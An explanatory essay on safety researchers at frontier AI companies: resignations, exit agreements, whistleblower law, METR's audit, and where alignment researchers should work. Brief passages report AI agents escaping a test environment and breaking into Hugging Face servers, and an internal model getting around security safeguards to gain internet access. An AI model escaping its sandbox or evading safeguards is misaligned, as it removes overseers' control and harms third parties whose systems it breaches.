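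The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". People close to the team told reporters that it had never received the promised share of computing power.

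Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, it would have mattered less as the company grew, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI quadrupled its supply, that fifth would be only 5% of the new total. Outsiders also couldn't see how the company divided its computing power. Unlike Anthropic with its safeguards against jailbreaks, OpenAI didn't have to report publicly on how it was keeping this promise, so a manager could give the team less than its share with little fear that outsiders would notice.

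### The price of criticism

Many former employees believed they could not criticise OpenAI as Leike had. When they left, the company gave them an agreement that barred them from ever disparaging it or revealing that the agreement existed. In Hirschman's terms, employees who chose exit had to give up voice as well, because anyone who did not sign within sixty days would lose their vested equity. This was a stake in the company that they had already earned, and it could be worth millions of dollars. Even those who signed had reason to be careful, since OpenAI could exclude them from the events where they could sell their stake.

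Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 without signing its exit agreement, which included a promise not to criticise the company. He expected to lose his equity, but he was free to talk about the agreement. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then found company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers over equity. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

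Kokotajlo and Piper got a quick result partly because the agreements put every employee's money at risk, including that of employees who weren't worried about AI. OpenAI also gave up very little by dropping the agreements. Leike's request was much more expensive because he wanted computing power that the company could use for its products.

In June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter called "Right to Warn". VentureBeat counted eleven current or former OpenAI researchers among them, along with one current and one former member of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would stop using agreements that prevented criticism about risk, give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, support open criticism, and not punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories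 argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for them because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless without offering many details. Confidentiality agreements explain some of the vagueness, but readers still had little to judge. OpenAI had already dropped its exit agreements, and it replied that employees could use an anonymous hotline. The letter therefore seems to have changed little at OpenAI immediately. The letter's last principle would have taken the most control from companies, because it would have let employees decide for themselves that the internal channels had failed.

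### METR and three dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the nonprofit that had helped develop safety frameworks, for an independent audit. METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI did not have to give METR access, and METR needed OpenAI employees to explain what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company and that his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. In September, Altman promised to go further and commit to outside evaluators with "employee-like access", in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

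At the start of October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, which it did not describe. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

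Each of the three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not finished doing so. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and he said he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

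In a joint letter on 8 October, they also denied that they had leaked concerns to The Information, a technology news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors much less access.

Both sides could be partly right. Korbak may have broken a rule about information while doing what he understood to be his job, since an auditor with employee-like access needs material that a company would normally keep secret. Wang says OpenAI gave her a reason unrelated to METR, which makes it less likely that the company dismissed all three for helping the auditor. But if her account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed her over access that it had granted and failed to withdraw. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but outsiders can't check its version as a result.

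In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback after checking it for sensitive material. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that the details came from Aschenbrenner himself.

Whoever is right about October, other employees can see that three colleagues lost their jobs over information, and they don't know exactly what was forbidden. If METR asks one of them for a document, that employee now has a reason to refuse until a lawyer approves it. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing rules on what its staff may tell an auditor.

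### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of racing toward AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that many executives toned down their fears for the press. He thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

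Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a particular violation. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would force it to "cut corners". He gave up money by leaving after only four months, two months before his equity would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

His first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on Anthropic's safeguards, had resigned in February 2026 with a similar warning that drew about a million views.

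Paddo, a technology blogger, attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues, who publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called him "correct", put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

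Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts more weight on timing. Americans had turned against the industry's data centres earlier that year, and by September 64% of people in one survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also suggests that people may have found the warning more believable because they kept seeing it. Repetition can have this effect whether a warning is true or false, so the number of views is weak evidence that Coxon was right. Hubinger's endorsement is better evidence that serious researchers held these fears, but his 10% is a personal estimate.

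Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Most were Democrats, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the committee overseeing the Commerce Department, called the warning "scary as hell". BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely joined these debates. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent and that the House had only four working days left before the November election. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility.

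Work on some of the proposals also began before Coxon resigned. Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting his bill to pause advanced AI, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had said in July that he had been working on legislation for "quite a while". Coxon probably made more lawmakers willing to talk about a bill, but none of the main federal bills on frontier AI had become law by early December.

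### A postponed training run

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to slow down. He told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Paddo pointed out that they agreed about the danger but differed over the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

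On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and other work, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

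Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's research at Anthropic gives another way to judge it. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks of progress at the new speed equals

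6 × 2 = 12

weeks at the old one. But pretraining is only one stage of development. Anthropic can keep improving models it has already pretrained, so the delay may cost it much less than six weeks of total progress.

One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have been busy with later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody at the company would expose it. That is plausible for an outright fake, since many employees would know. It is less reassuring about a real pause that requires little sacrifice, because employees would have no wrongdoing to report.

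Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. OpenAI, however, delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's delay Coxon caused. The company made a real change within three months of his resignation, and he had drawn public attention to its caution. But in July, before he resigned, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Altman also wrote in September that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Amodei's first essay probably took longer than four days to prepare, since several chief executives responded to it at once. Coxon may have made it harder for Anthropic to publish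 such an essay and then do nothing.

No law required the delay, so Anthropic can end it when its managers are satisfied. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so it now has public shareholders who could object to a longer delay. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests they did not object to this one, though investors may have had other reasons to buy.

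### What the law protects

SB 53, the California law on frontier AI, contains the most specific American protection for the people in these disputes. It started in early 2025 largely as a whistleblower bill, before Senator Wiener added the rules on safety frameworks. A developer may not punish certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law's other rules. It also may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it, and regularly inform their directors. This requirement is close to one of the requests in the "Right to Warn" letter.

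If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof matters in a dispute like OpenAI's, because the employer has most of the evidence about its reasons.

SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon trained models, so he probably would not have qualified. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but it doesn't list the press, the public or a nonprofit such as METR. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, yet those conversations would not count as protected reports unless he had also raised the same danger with someone on the list.

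California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Federal securities law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and this should now include Anthropic's staff. It would help someone who found that the company had lied to investors about its safeguards, but it would do less for someone with Coxon's complaint, because Anthropic had already warned in its filing that AI might pose existential risks to humanity. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The European Union's AI Act extends general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. These rules can even protect people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act on an earlier report.

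A bill before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers part of any penalty that resulted from their reports, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Such payments seem to have encouraged employees to expose health-care fraud, but they only help if the company has broken a rule, and most of what Coxon described was legal.

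The council could also subpoena the companies, which Coxon could not do. It invited him to testify alongside their representatives on 5 October, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after the speaker's office warned them of a possible subpoena.

### What each choice achieved

Leaving quietly seems to have had the least effect on the company people left. About 30 OpenAI employees had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks), and by August 2024 only about 16 of them were still there. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Hirschman's railway managers lost their most demanding customers in the same way. These exits led to no public change at OpenAI, although managers may have made private concessions to keep the people who remained.

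Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both left for Anthropic, a competitor (Fortune, 2024). If they improved alignment work there, their exit may have reduced risk across the industry even though it weakened OpenAI's safety staff. But it could also have helped Anthropic compete, putting more pressure on OpenAI to hurry.

People who left publicly had very different results. Kokotajlo revealed specific agreements that OpenAI could cancel in a week. Leike said OpenAI had failed to support his team, but the team had already lost its leaders and the company did not restore it. Coxon gave less specific information but reached far more people than either. He drew attention to a danger with no agreed remedy, and the response was correspondingly broad and slow.

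Coxon also needed support from people who stayed at Anthropic. If Hubinger had resigned a month earlier, he would have been another former employee supporting Coxon. As Anthropic's head of alignment science, he could confirm what people inside the company believed, and he made it difficult for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who had misunderstood. Staff who stay can also do the safety work when a company decides to put more effort into it, as Microsoft's security engineers did in 2002. Anthropic's 100 transferred employees will need colleagues who already know how to do alignment research.

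Working with an outside evaluator produced a detailed account of what had gone wrong with OpenAI's agents, written by people the company did not employ. None of the resignations produced such an account. Korbak and Balesni probably contributed more checkable evidence to the public debate than Coxon did, through a process OpenAI had approved. They lost their jobs within about five weeks of METR's report, and their work with METR may or may not have been the reason.

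METR was in a safer position than OpenAI's employees, since OpenAI could refuse to work with METR but could not fire METR's researchers. In November METR published its findings on Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with staff. But Anthropic had invited METR in, as OpenAI had. Amodei has since proposed a law requiring AI companies to accept evaluators with employee-like access, which would let evaluators keep working at a company even if its managers no longer wanted them there.

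## The arguments over where alignment researchers should work

An alignment researcher who wants frontier AI companies to be more careful can join one of them, as Tomek Korbak joined OpenAI, or examine them from outside at an organisation such as METR. People who give career advice in this field disagree about which is better, and several of them work in the kind of organisation they argue for.

### Where safety researchers work now

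By a rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Around 90 of the technical researchers were at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 50 and METR about 30. Most of the others worked at small nonprofits, start-ups and university groups.

These figures miss many academics and Chinese researchers who do similar work under other names. They also look too low for the companies. In November 2026 Anthropic alone was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other work, more than the rough total for all four companies a year earlier.

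Companies pay much better than most alternatives, and their staff usually receive equity as well. Government institutes can't match their salaries, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Frontier companies also spend billions of dollars a year on computing power, while the American government's AI testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

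### What employees learn before everyone else

Alignment researchers at AI companies may have stronger models, more computing power and better experimental tools than outside researchers, and they work near the people who would use their results. Until a company releases its newest model or gives them access, outside researchers usually can't test, for example, whether the model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched.

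Employees also have private information. In *How useful is the information you get* (2026), Buck Shlegeris estimated that the information from a job at a frontier company would help him as much as learning everything 2.5 months earlier than he otherwise would. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

He considered three kinds of knowledge. He thought the most valuable was knowledge of how companies train their current models to behave well, what goes wrong and how they fix it. For example, very little is public about how companies shape a model's character. Employees also see how colleagues react to signs of misalignment and which of them make good decisions under pressure. All of this is hard to judge from outside, even though none of it is exactly secret.

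Early knowledge of new models matters less than it used to. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, a model trained to reason at length, secret for ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results a month after it began using the model internally. Shlegeris ranks secrets about algorithms last, because few have been very relevant to safety.

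Companies keep some projects secret from most of their staff, and employees have to wait like everyone else for news about competitors. Shlegeris guesses that being a technical employee closes somewhat more than half the gap between what an outside researcher like him knows and what the chief executive knows.

The 2.5-month figure is his guess, and he says he is not very sure of it. He talks to company staff all the time, so a researcher without such contacts would learn more than he would from taking a job inside. He is also an outsider, which gives him a reason to believe that outsiders know enough. However, the company employees he asked gave similar estimates.

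Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink for a while and then grow, possibly by a lot. If a company's AI speeds up the company's research and puts it far ahead of its rivals, it will have less need to release its best models. Companies may also sell more finished products, which reveal less about the underlying models. California's SB 53 works against this, but the reports it requires on internally used models are confidential, so they help officials more than independent researchers.

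A month of foresight also becomes more valuable as research speeds up. If the pace doubles, 2.5 months of foresight covers as much new development as five months did before. An outside researcher might then spend half a year studying a problem in a kind of model companies had already stopped using.

### A few people who can install a safeguard

Shlegeris has made a case for insiders too, in a 2025 post called "Ten people on the inside". According to Karnofsky, in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours titled *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Shlegeris argues that a very small number of people who care about safety could make a big difference inside a company.

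Outsiders can invent and publish a way to catch a misbehaving AI agent, but someone at an AI company has to notice the method, adapt it to the company's systems and get a manager's permission to run it. A company that cares little about catastrophe might still agree if the method is cheap and an employee offers to do the work.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, took this idea further, suggesting that a worried researcher should perhaps join the most reckless company where she could be happy and productive. She might have more leverage there, because the careful companies already have plenty of people like her.

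Karnofsky thinks working at a less careful company is right for a minority of safety researchers. He says researchers often do better work among colleagues who share their aims, and that a careful company should be able to attract better staff by being careful. It would lose that advantage if most of the best safety researchers went to its worst competitors. He has also noticed that companies tend to replace departing safety staff with people who had been making models more capable, so a new safety researcher may just allow one of those people to return to that work.

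One proposed rule of thumb is that eight or nine out of ten alignment researchers should go to the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two should go where they are needed more. If 100 researchers followed it, 10 to 20 would join less careful companies, enough to put ten people inside one or two of them.

The rule of joining the most responsible company favors Anthropic, which many of these researchers would choose. Karnofsky also says that people who joined a company because it needed them more seem to have felt worse about the result. Their feelings are weak evidence of how much influence they had, because a lone objector can be miserable at a company and still introduce a safeguard that nobody else there would have added.

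Karnofsky's case for working at Anthropic relies on the company being both careful and competitive. It can develop safeguards that are cheap enough for rivals to copy, put pressure on those rivals by winning recruits who care about safety, and tell the world how widely used models behave. He doubts that an organisation without leading models could do these things as well. But he does not think everyone should work there. One reason he gives for his own choice is that he is married to one of Anthropic's founders, so he could not have offered the neutrality that nonprofits can. Most researchers would lose more neutrality by joining than he did.

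Researchers can also have influence beyond their employers. Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic and now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies what happens inside AI models. By September 2025, he had mentored about 50 people in four years, according to an interview with 80,000 Hours.

### Whether employees can change a company's decisions

80,000 Hours thinks some safety jobs at frontier companies are among the most useful anywhere, but it advises readers not to take one mainly to influence the company's culture or decisions. It warns that complaints and resignations often achieve nothing and may backfire. An employee who argues badly about the risk of catastrophe can convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak. 80,000 Hours recommends that employees spend almost all their time doing their jobs well, because managers listen more to criticism from high performers.

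The advice fits what happened at Microsoft, where Andrew Harris repeatedly asked for a warning to be issued and never got one. Michael Howard did better, but he had a remedy that his chairman wanted. The guide's current version, from August 2024, is more hopeful about small companies. Frontier companies have grown since then, so a single employee's opinion probably counts for less.

In 2026, many employees instead sought influence outside their companies, including those who signed the July petition on pacing AI development. In September, OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Coxon resigned a day later. Fortune (2026) counted his departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at frontier companies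 since 2023.

These employees got attention because they worked on the technology, which supports the case for having worried people inside the companies. But the petition suggests that its signers did not expect to slow their companies down by themselves.

Outsiders can sometimes win a concession with little effort. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded campaigns to get grocers and other food companies to stop selling eggs from caged hens. He says that once some companies had agreed, ten protesters could be enough to get a pledge from the next. He thinks perhaps half of the companies, or more, kept their pledges. Campaigners for legislation, by contrast, had to fight over every line.

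The cage-free pledges were cheap, and Karnofsky suspects that many useful AI safeguards are too. Someone first has to identify them, and researchers at universities or nonprofits can do much of that work. However, hardly anyone outside an AI company can check whether it is monitoring its agents, whereas a shopper can read "cage-free" on an egg carton. A pledge to monitor agents may be of little use to campaigners until an evaluator such as METR can verify it.

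### The case against joining

80,000 Hours considers faster AI development the main reason not to join a frontier AI company. Most jobs there, including those in sales, recruitment and fundraising, help the company build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. The 80,000 Hours guide recommends avoiding such jobs unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders.

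Alignment jobs are harder to judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Some critics conclude that nearly all safety research at these companies serves the business. They say it makes the products usable and reassures governments, while the problem of controlling systems smarter than people stays unsolved. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree about which research does.

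An anonymous adviser quoted in the guide argued that one person can't speed up AI development much. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field's effort. This probably understates the effect, because a few companies build the most powerful models and a researcher there has far more computing power than the average conference author. That computing power would also make her safety research more productive, so it doesn't settle whether she would do more to advance safety or to speed up AI development.

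Some applicants reason that if they turn down a job, the company will hire someone else. 80,000 Hours replies that the company presumably chose them because it expected them to do the job better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. This reply is less convincing for junior research jobs with hundreds of nearly equal applicants. Training programmes in AI safety expected more than 2,000 graduates in 2026, so a company can often replace one who declines.

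A respected researcher also lends credibility to the company she joins. Friends and officials may assume she has looked into its plans and approves of them. She can reduce this effect by publishing her disagreements when she starts and by agreeing beforehand with the company on what she may write without its permission. She can't remove it, because most people will learn where she works without reading her reservations.

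Equity creates a more obvious conflict. Suppose a researcher holds $4 million in shares and is deciding whether to recommend a delay that would lower their price by 5%. The delay would cost her $200,000. In his interview with Karnofsky, Wiblin said Karnofsky's family had a stake of tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and said people should not simply trust him. He added that ideology and personal history also distort people's views.

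A company can remove a financial interest more easily than an ideology, by paying safety staff in cash instead of shares. A promise to give shares to charity helps less than it seems to, because the owner will still want the charity to get as much as possible. Giving up equity can also make a warning more believable. Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Inside the company, though, an employee who still owns shares may be more persuasive when she asks for a delay, because her colleagues can see that she would lose money too.

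Friends may influence a researcher at an AI company more than money does. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees can come to take risks less seriously just because those around them do. The 80,000 Hours guide suggests keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. Outsiders face a similar problem, since a nonprofit's staff may hesitate to disagree with its donors, some of whom may soon be rich Anthropic employees.

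Finally, an employee who discovers something alarming may be unable to talk about it. Defenders of inside work often say that somebody has to be there to raise the alarm. Critics answer that companies show their most sensitive work only to senior staff, so a new recruit may never see the evidence. Shlegeris's description of companies that keep projects from their own employees gives this some support. A whistleblower can also usually raise the alarm only once, because the company will keep her away from sensitive work afterwards even if the law protects her job. She may therefore wait for clearer evidence until her warning comes too late to matter.

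### A worked example

These arguments can be put into a simple calculation for one researcher choosing between two jobs for the next few years. Every number in it is invented. The benefit of each job is

chance that an important decision arises × chance that she sways it × value of swaying it − harm done by helping the company.

An alignment researcher changes a decision only if it would have gone the other way with someone else in her job. Suppose getting one company to fix a dangerous model before using it is worth 100 points. A regulator's order could bind four companies, which would make it worth 400 points.

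| | Company job | Regulator's job |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the decision arises | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that she sways it | 3% | 4% |
| Value of swaying it | 100 | 400 |
| Harm done by helping the company | 0.5 | 0 |
| Result | 1.3 | 0.8 |

For the company job, 0.60 × 0.03 × 100 gives 1.8, and subtracting the harm leaves 1.3. For the regulator's job, 0.05 × 0.04 × 400 gives 0.8. The regulator's 5% is low because the agency in this example has no legal power to stop a model, so it will rarely have an important decision to make. On these numbers she should join the company.

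If lawmakers gave the agency that power and the 5% rose to 20%, the regulator's job would be worth 3.2 points, more than twice as much as the company job. The two jobs would be equally valuable at about 8%. Which job is worth more depends heavily on the country and the year. American testers can't yet block a model, but the European Commission can already restrict one.

The value of the company job also depends on how much harm she does by helping the company. If that harm is 1 point instead of 0.5, the two jobs are equal, and above 1.8 points she would do more good by staying at home than by taking the company job. People who think a frontier company is making a catastrophe more likely will estimate a large harm. Those who think a careful company keeps worse ones from leading might estimate zero, or even count the company's success as a benefit. Much of the disagreement between critics and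 defenders of joining comes from this estimate, which is the hardest input to check.

A small change in her own influence can also matter. If her chance of swaying the company's decision is 2% instead of 3%, the company job falls to 0.7 and the regulator's job is slightly better. Her chance could easily be that low if several like-minded colleagues already work at the company.

The formula leaves out her ordinary research, which is the main reason many alignment researchers take a job. Suppose the company's models and computing power make that research worth one point more than it would be at the agency. The company job is then worth 2.3 points, and she should prefer the agency only if its chance of having an important decision to make exceeds about 14%. With the new law, the agency job would still be better, at 3.2 points.

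### Moving between inside and outside

A researcher can work both inside and outside companies over a career. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a nonprofit and then to the American government's testing centre. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made Devin Kim its president. He had been an early employee of xAI, where he led work on the tools and infrastructure behind its Grok models, according to the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). In the opposite direction, Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to run its relations with governments. He is a former justice of California's Supreme Court and had just led the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institution.

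Having worked at a particular company can count against a researcher in government. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the testing centre. It replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still settling in, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. An official said the department had decided on a different direction. Some people in the field blamed his connection to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

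His successor, Fall, soon left too, and was the second director to resign within three months, according to MeriTalk. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now alter or suppress its findings, while others hope that the connection will bring more money. An expert at an agency has little leverage if nobody there can act on or publish what she finds, so even the 4% in the example is uncertain.

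Retained equity is a more predictable obstacle. 80,000 Hours points out that governments and independent evaluators may worry about an applicant who still owns part of a company they test. American law generally bars federal officials from taking part in matters that affect their finances, so she would usually have to sell her shares or stay out of decisions about the company. Federal ethics rules also generally keep new officials out of cases involving a recent employer for a year, which is a problem for an agency that hired her for her knowledge of the company.

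The delay would make only some of her knowledge obsolete. If Shlegeris is right that inside information is worth about 2.5 months of foresight, most of her secrets about new models would be out of date long before the year ended. She would still know how the company makes decisions, which records it keeps and whom to ask for them. Dick Williams brought that kind of knowledge from the FDA to Richardson-Merrell in 1962, when the company wanted help satisfying the regulator.

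Moves toward a company raise the opposite worry, that an official or adviser will go easy on a future employer. Senior federal officials generally may not lobby their former agency for a year after leaving, but universities and nonprofits often have no such rule. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, advised the university's largest faculty on generative AI and helped it get access to models, including Anthropic's Claude. Less than three weeks after Harvard announced that he was stepping down as adviser, Anthropic named him to the trust that can appoint most of its board, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Nothing suggests that he favoured the company. He remains a professor and sits on the faculty's AI committee, so he now has a bridging role, and Harvard has to decide which committee discussions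 he should join.

Whether a researcher should work first inside or outside a frontier company depends on what she lacks. Someone early in her career can learn a great deal at a frontier company, and 80,000 Hours considers the experience among the best available for work in AI safety. If she starts outside, she can form and publish her own views before she has shares or close colleagues at a company, and later compare what she believes with what she wrote.

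A researcher also has to be able to afford to leave. High pay and equity that arrives in yearly instalments keep some people at companies longer than they think they should stay. If she may later want a job at a regulator or an evaluator, she should find out before joining whether she could sell her shares when she left, and what she would still be allowed to say about the company.
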